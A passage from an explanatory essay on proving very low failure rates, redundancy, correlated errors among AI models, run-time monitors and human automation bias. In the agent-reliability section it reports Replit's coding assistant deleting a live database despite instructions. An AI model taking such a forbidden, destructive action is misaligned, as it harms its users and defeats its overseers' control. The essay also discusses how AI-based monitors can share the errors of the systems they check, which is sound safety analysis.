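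A system also has to be much better than its target to have a fair chance of passing. One with exactly the permitted fault rate has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 15 million trials without a fault, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. If the testers see one fault, they need about 24 million trials in total to support the same claim. If the engineers repair that fault, they have a new program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so the earlier trials are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

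All of this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Fifteen million landings in clear weather, for example, are no evidence of how often a landing system will fail in fog. It also assumes that the testers can recognise a wrong result.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than once in a billion hours. They calculated that a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but they say the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten.

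One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the improvement and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take more than 300,000 years.

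The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so fixing later ones tends to improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

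Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, needs only about 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the same target. This helps with systems that make occasional decisions, provided that testers can generate realistic cases and check the answers quickly. It doesn't help with flight control, which handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use.

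They also consider having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the predicted reliability is extremely high, but showing that they do requires as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an assessor's earlier belief. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The assessor can conclude that the program will probably run for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed so before the test.

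### Evidence from process, proof and experience

An assessor may have good reasons for such a belief. The developers may have followed a strict process, a mathematician may have proved that the program matches its specification, or similar programs may have worked for years. Aviation regulators certify software largely on this kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini quote industry guidelines that set no numerical requirements for software errors, because methods for estimating the probability of such errors were judged not trustworthy enough. The guidelines call for good development practice instead.

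A development method's past successes give only limited assurance that its next system will meet the target failure rate. If all n systems produced by a method have met the target, an assessor with no other information should put the chance that the next one will also meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90 per cent. It is also hard to know that the first eight met the target, since nobody could test them to that level either.

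Proof has different weaknesses. The people or programs that produce a proof can make mistakes, and even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Such a proof would not have caught the wrong requirement in the Mars Polar Lander's software. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

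Field experience is the most direct of these, but it comes late. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If none of them ever had the failure in question, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit on its rate of about 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times too high to confirm a rate of one per billion hours.

Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, though Littlewood and Strigini don't think it closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they returned to the question and found that computers had become fast enough to simulate far more testing. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the results was right. They also complained that engineers still could not agree on what level of reliability compliance with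 IEC 61508 justifies claiming for a system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard lists statistical testing as "highly recommended" at SIL 4, although it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

The most promising idea in the 2011 article is to estimate the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. If an assessor is justifiably 90 per cent sure that it has none, the chance that it ever causes a dangerous failure is at most 10 per cent, however long it runs. A one-in-a-billion failure rate gives the fleet the same chance over 30 years, but this approach doesn't require the assessor to measure such a tiny rate. The assessor must still justify the 90 per cent figure, however, and if the program does have dangerous faults, it might fail often.

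Other evidence does count, as the reply to the testing argument says, and the record of airliners suggests that good practice can produce very reliable software. But this evidence does not let someone with a new kind of system confirm one in a billion before using it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in some cases, and that an organisation which only follows a standard may miss the chance to reduce a risk. That seems a sensible middle position. Owners should at least work out what testing would cost for a target like the invented budget of 2 in 10 million uses.

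Designers can also avoid needing such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power that let nobody assume safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. They later objected to readers who took a figure like this as a universal limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

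### How AI agents perform

Most tests of AI agents are not designed to support claims about rare failures. They usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. From GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, they took 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The team used only 26 of its original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

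| Group | What the metrics cover | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Result, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated identical runs |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded requests | Made each change and compared accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, how serious the breaches were | Had a language model review the runs |

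An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single measure.

The team separates reliability from accuracy. An agent that fails the same task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency, although in ordinary engineering terms it has no reliability. Their overall score therefore does not estimate how often an agent does what people need. It also leaves out safety, which they report separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

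Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed in another run. They handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some still had trouble with requests that were reworded without a change in meaning. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

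Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA most newer models were worse than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. An agent needs this ability if it is to handle easy cases itself and pass hard ones to a person. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breaches were incorrect charges and refunds.

The February 2026 preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has a flaw in its formula for consistency. The formula divides the variation between runs by the maximum possible at the same success rate. For pass-or-fail results, this ratio is the same for any record that includes both passes and failures, so an agent that completes a task four times out of five scores no better than one that completes it twice out of five. The team later corrected the metric. For the ICML 2026 version, they tested 15 models and again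 found that agents had become far more capable but "only slightly more reliable".

The team also argues that its metrics could have given warning of real incidents, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make such changes. That is plausible, but matching a metric to a failure is easy after the fact. The tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not attacks.

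For rare failures, the larger problem is that the benchmarks are too small. An agent that passed all five runs of each of the study's 165 GAIA tasks would have 825 clean trials. By the 3/n rule, its fault rate would then be below about 1 in 275, but that upper bound is about 18,000 times the rate that the invented budget permits. The real bound would be even higher, because five runs of one task are not five independent samples of the work an agent might meet.

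### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. This suits a user who can pick out the good answer, such as a programmer with tests that reject bad code. Someone who relies on the agent without checking needs to know pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts.

A hypothetical agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 99.999 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. Over 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 1 in 38,000. A system that just met the budget would have about a four in five chance of completing a year of a million uses without a fault.

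A second agent might always complete the same nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth. Its accuracy is the same as the first agent's, but its pass@k and pass^k are both 90 per cent. Its owners can find out which tasks it fails and assign those to people. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, showed a substantial gap between the two measures for every model, so real agents are at least partly like the first one.

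METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon, and measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

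METR gets these figures by fitting a curve to a model's successes on tasks of different lengths. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent increases the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, and here it cut the horizon to a quarter. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 99 per cent would be about 36 seconds. At the budget's limit of 2 faults in 10 million, it would be less than a thousandth of a second. No task is that short, so the curve is useless at such extremes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but at the budget's limit even a horizon 100 times as long would be less than a tenth of a second.

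There are other reasons not to treat a horizon as a safety figure. METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score, and failing them harms nobody. Few would take a person more than a day or so, which makes the horizons of the strongest recent models hard to measure. A 50 per cent horizon also doesn't distinguish a model that completes half the tasks of that length every time from one that completes every such task half the time.

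An agent that failed once in 100 uses would be unusually reliable by the standards of these tests. In the invented budget, it would produce 10,000 faults a year, and the supervisors and the last barrier would together have to stop all but one in 10 million of them. Showing by direct testing that they could meet this limit would take about 30 million faults.

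## Building a dependable system from parts that fail

An unreliable part can be used in a very safe system if the design keeps its failures from causing harm. Safety engineers consider the possible measures in a rough order, starting with removing the hazard. If they can't remove it, they look for a fail-safe state, then for dangerous actions that an interlock could block. Next they consider redundancy, which means having several parts do the same job, and diversity, which means making those parts different so that they are less likely to share a flaw. They can also limit what the unreliable part may do. The earlier measures are usually better because they depend on fewer things working when something goes wrong. However, none of them is always available, and most dangerous systems need several measures.

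### Removing, stopping and blocking

A chemical plant that makes a toxic ingredient only as needed never has 50 tonnes of it on site, so a software failure can't release that much. This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault or on a safety device working. But often a machine can't do its job without the hazard. A radiotherapy machine needs a powerful beam, and an aircraft needs fuel. Removing a hazard from one place can also move it to another. A waterworks that stores less chlorine may need more tanker deliveries through the town.

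If a hazard cannot be removed, the system may still have a fail-safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red without anyone having to work out which program was wrong.

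Some of an aircraft's functions can stop during flight, even though the aircraft itself can't. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew had backup procedures for landing. This would not work for a function that the aircraft needs at every moment, so designers have to look for a fail-safe state one function at a time. Stopping also has a drawback, because an operator whose trains often stop for no reason will want to make the system less sensitive.

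When a system has to keep running, an interlock can block a particular dangerous action whatever the cause, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did. This works only if someone has identified the danger in advance and a sensor can detect it. Interlocks work badly when the same action is dangerous at one time and essential at another. For example, shutting down an engine may save an aircraft if the engine is on fire, but may destroy the aircraft if no other engine is working.

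### The arithmetic of voting

The theory of redundancy goes back to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine could be more reliable than its components. His basic method was to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them returned. If each machine is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

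**3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³**

If each machine fails once in 1,000 demands, the majority fails about 3 times in a million, which is more than 300 times better.

The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, the whole system can't do much better than that, however good the three machines are. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands and voting repeatedly among them, so that no single component decided the result. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each making an error once in 200 operations. It would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors, and 17,500 copies would make it 1,600 times more reliable than that. He thought this impractical with the technology of his day.

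Such a large improvement from 25 per cent more hardware depends on the errors being independent. Von Neumann stated this as a condition, and his design shuffled the wires between stages so that errors would not build up in the same group.

Real copies usually share something, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistake in the manual. Suppose a tenth of each machine's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause then defeats the vote 100 times in a million demands, while independent failures defeat it only 2.4 times. The system fails about 102 times in a million demands, nearly always because of the shared cause.

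| Share of failures common to all copies | Three copies, failures per million demands | Five copies, failures per million demands |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 102 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding two more machines to the original three reduces the total from 102 failures in a million to 100. Finding and removing half of the shared causes reduces it to about 52. But the designer seldom knows what fraction of failures is shared. In this example, three copies come close to the advertised 3 in a million only if far fewer than one failure in 300 is shared.

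Identical copies of a program all have the same bugs, so they belong in the bottom row for that kind of failure. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, distinguishes hardware wear from design mistakes. Redundancy can help a great deal with hardware parts that wear out, because they tend to do so at different times, but this benefit does not automatically extend to mistakes in a design.

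### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system selects an output by vote. Its supporters expected people working apart to make different mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and designed their experiment to test this.

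Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. They produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested extensively.

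Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. In one shared mistake, programmers checking whether three points lay on a line allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

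The finding started an angry dispute. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis was a pioneer of N-version programming and later co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and failures. The critics said the programmers had followed a casual process on a small classroom problem, and that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. They cited their own experiment at UCLA, where identical faults were rare.

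Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They also said that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, which are what defeat a vote. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults had often caused failures on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The later NASA study, whose team included one of the critics, again found that failures were not independent.

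Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, partly because they claimed so little. They said only that independence did not hold for their problem and that calculations based on it might be too optimistic. Voting still reduced failures about seventeenfold. On average, one version failed 7 times in 10,000, and a group of three failed 4 times in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million, given the individual rates.

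Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that three versions give a wrong result only if their wrong answers match, since otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that, by this reasoning, any program would become perfectly reliable by stopping every time. Their reply is decisive for an aircraft's flight controls, which must keep working, but the objection deserves more credit than they gave it. A railway signal can turn red when the versions disagree, so a disagreement there is much less dangerous than a shared wrong answer.

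*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

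That improvement came largely from outvoting a few bad programs. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same inputs. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a geometry mistake. Many agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Voting could not correct this when two of the three programs made the same mistake.

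### Shared errors among AI models

Asking several AI models the same question costs far less than hiring several teams of programmers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

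This makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, and they both miss five of the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to three of those five, they agree on 88 questions, and about 3.4 per cent of their shared answers are wrong. If their errors were independent, and each wrong answer were chosen at random from three wrong options, the figure would be about 0.4 per cent.

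Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judged which of two answers was better. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, leading models from different companies scored 0.42, about the same as two of Google's Gemini models. Leading models paired with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 0.07. The weaker models therefore supply more independent evidence, but they also make more mistakes, so including them does not always improve the vote.

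*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that buying models from different companies is a poor guarantee of diversity, because the companies train on much of the same public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. An owner who wants two independent models has to ask the companies about all three, and may not get an answer.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models with the right answer were often outnumbered. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

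Results for code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Among programs that passed basic tests, 88 per cent were fully correct. Voting among five raised this to 91 per cent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped much more than asking one model for unconventional solutions, but no combination beat the best model alone. Many of the models were small or fairly old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This result is more worrying for safety, because accidents often begin with unusual conditions, where a second opinion seems to add least.

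The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3 per cent, which is far more than the average correlation predicted. If 15 independent models were each wrong a tenth of the time, they would all be wrong together on one question in a quadrillion. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some may be errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found flawed questions among those that nearly every model had supposedly got wrong in the same way. But the true rate would have to be several orders of magnitude lower before a vote could meet a limit like 2 in 10 million.

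### A simple monitor for a complex controller

If several complex parts are likely to share errors, it may be better to pair one complex part with something much simpler. The complex controller does the work, and a small monitor checks its planned actions. When the controller gets too close to danger, the monitor switches to a basic backup, such as braking. Engineers often call this run-time assurance. They don't have to prove that the controller is always right, as long as the monitor and the backup can keep its errors within safe limits.

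Imagine a delivery vehicle that drives itself at up to 10 metres per second. Its software is too complicated to verify. A separate monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and applies the brakes if the vehicle gets closer than:

**speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

If a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, the monitor must start to react at least 15 metres from the wall. It only has to detect the last point at which braking will still work, and it can do that without identifying the reason the controller is driving towards the wall.

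This makes the testing problem from earlier much easier. Suppose the controller heads dangerously towards an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor fails no more than once in 10,000 such approaches, the vehicle will crash at most once in 10 million hours. Confirming the monitor's failure rate takes about 30,000 test approaches without a failure, whereas confirming the crash rate on the road takes about 30 million hours of driving without a crash.

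However, the test approaches have to resemble the ones that the controller's mistakes produce. If the controller and the monitor use the same camera, and fog causes both to miss the wall, the monitor will fail when the vehicle needs it. The monitor also relies on its model of the world. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, and a monitor that waits until it is 15 metres from the wall will let it crash. A larger margin would prevent this but stop the vehicle more often when nothing is wrong. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its monitor needs a backup that can keep it flying.

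So the monitor has to measure the danger, recognise it in time, and have a safe alternative. These conditions are much harder to meet when the controller produces open-ended outputs such as advice, plans or computer code. No instrument measures how close a paragraph is to causing harm. A check on a medical program can reject a dose a hundred times too large, but an ordinary dose may kill a patient who is allergic to the drug. To catch that mistake, the monitor needs the patient's records and some medical knowledge. A monitor that could recognise every bad answer would be about as complicated as the system it checks, and just as hard to verify. If designers use another AI model as the monitor instead, it may make the same errors as the first.

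Some open-ended outputs are easier to check than to produce. A small program can verify every step of a long mathematical proof, though it can't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. More often, designers have to leave the output unrestricted and put the monitor at the point where it triggers an action. For example, a payment system can enforce a daily limit without evaluating why an AI agent is sending the money. The limit has to apply to the total, since an agent could otherwise make thousands of small payments that each look harmless. The limit caps the loss, but payments within it can still be wrong, and this kind of monitoring offers no protection when the dangerous action is a person following bad advice.

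### How redundancy backfires

Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall because it adds components that can fail. For example, if two computers disconnect whenever they disagree, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the pair will disconnect about twice in 1,000 hours. This is worthwhile if wrong outputs are dangerous and disconnecting is harmless, but not if people need the function to continue. A voter or switch also connects parts that were previously separate, so one fault may affect all of them.

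Expecting redundancy can also lead people to accept worse parts. Knight and Leveson describe supporters of N-version programming who argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference. One even suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing two versions by running them against each other and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed. This makes testing much cheaper, but it can't find a mistake that both versions share, and voting won't catch that mistake later either.

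People who check the same work may relax for a similar reason. In a hypothetical example, an inspector working alone misses one fault in 10. If two inspectors are each that careful and their misses are independent, only one fault in 100 gets past both. But if each relies on the other and misses four in 10, 16 in 100 get past both, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone. The pair does worse whenever each inspector misses more than about 32 per cent of faults. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* relied on his crew in this way when he assumed that they had closed the bow doors. An organisation that adds a second checker therefore has to measure how many faults get past both when each knows about the other.

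## How well people catch a machine's errors

The most common safeguard against a machine's errors is a person who watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Owners like it because it is cheap to add and seems to work against any fault, including ones nobody has foreseen. Its effectiveness depends on the probability that the person misses an error, which in experiments has ranged from about 8 to about 65 per cent.

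### Why watching is a hard job

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argues that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers also leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

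Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also mask a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, the controller may keep topping it up, so the level looks normal until the pump can't keep up.

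The operator may also be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge writes that the human monitor of such a computer "has been given an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why they should prefer the operator's when the two disagree.

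Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice and be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency doesn't allow that much time.

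Emergencies usually call for unusual actions, so they require more skill than normal running, but operators of automated systems have had less practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She doesn't think a person can help at all when a failure develops within seconds. She says a plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

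### Steady machines and changing ones

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for rare faults is too strong, at least for short periods. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated between a low share and a high one every ten minutes for others.

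After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse at catching what it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whether or not the system was steady. The problem therefore seems to come from both boredom and having other work to do. However, we can learn little from half-hour sessions with frequent faults about how well someone would monitor a quiet display for a whole night.

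The group's earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The steady system caught 14 for half of its users and nine for the other half, while the changing system switched between 14 and nine. After the first 40 minutes, people with the changing system caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the steady system continued to catch far fewer. When the researchers turned off the automatic monitor for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the steady system improved but remained behind the other group.

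People did not monitor significantly better when the steady system caught nine malfunctions than when it caught 14. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to watch better when there was more to find. Each group was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, so people may have neglected the monitor partly because they were following instructions, although they were also told that it was unreliable and needed supervision.

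Even the better steady system failed once every five minutes on average, which would be intolerable in a real aircraft. The experiment shows how people's attention drifts from a machine that fails often but predictably. But a laboratory can't easily measure whether people would miss 60 or 99 per cent of errors when a machine fails once a year, because each participant would have to be observed for years.

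### Missing alerts and wrong instructions

In Skitka's flight-simulation task, 80 students each dealt with 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The others had only the gauges and a map.

Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

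On average, they thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it really announced 94 per cent. They trusted the aid less than its record justified, but still relied on it when the gauges contradicted it. An organisation that asks its staff how much they trust a machine may therefore learn very little about how closely they check it.

The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which reports the experiment, says in its abstract that people without the aid did better. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all events together.

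The students gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If every mistake is equally bad, they were better off with the aid. They would have been worse off if a mistake on one of the 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the 88. That could easily be true in a plant where the aid handles routine problems and fails on unusual ones.

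Drivers may fail to act even on a danger directly in front of them. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Because the experimenters arranged for the car to fail, this figure measures how often people didn't intervene when it failed, not how often such cars have accidents.

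### Experts and AI advice

Professionals might do better than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and not much experience. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did it again with help from a real AI program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

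On average, the estimates were off by about 14 percentage points without the program and about 12 with it. But a pathologist often needs to know whether a sample is above or below a threshold, because some genetic tests are unreliable if it contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert followed the program's advice and moved the estimate from one side of this threshold to the other. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, but 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

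Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments), and cite earlier medical studies that found 6 to 11 per cent. The 560 assessments include those in which the program was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate would be higher as a share of the cases where the program was wrong and the expert had been right, so these figures are not the probability that an expert will miss a program's error. However, experts often disagree with themselves on this task, and the study had no second round without the program, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

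Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts were misled 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But when they were misled under time pressure, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points when they had more time. More experienced experts relied on the program less. People relied on it more when they felt confident about their assisted answer, so confidence is weak evidence that someone has checked.

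*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

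The analysis used only the easier images, in which participants could see all the features they needed. The researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would switch to the AI's answer 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and members of the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

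The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a crude measure of skill. Both groups also treated the AI's advice much like a human analyst's, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

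In February 2026, two academics at Wharton business school proposed a stronger term, "cognitive surrender", for people who give up their own judgement and adopt the AI's, The Straits Times reports. The term fits the students who followed all six wrong instructions better than it fits the pathologists, whose final estimates still gave slightly more weight to their own first judgement than to the program's.

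### When people overrule the machine

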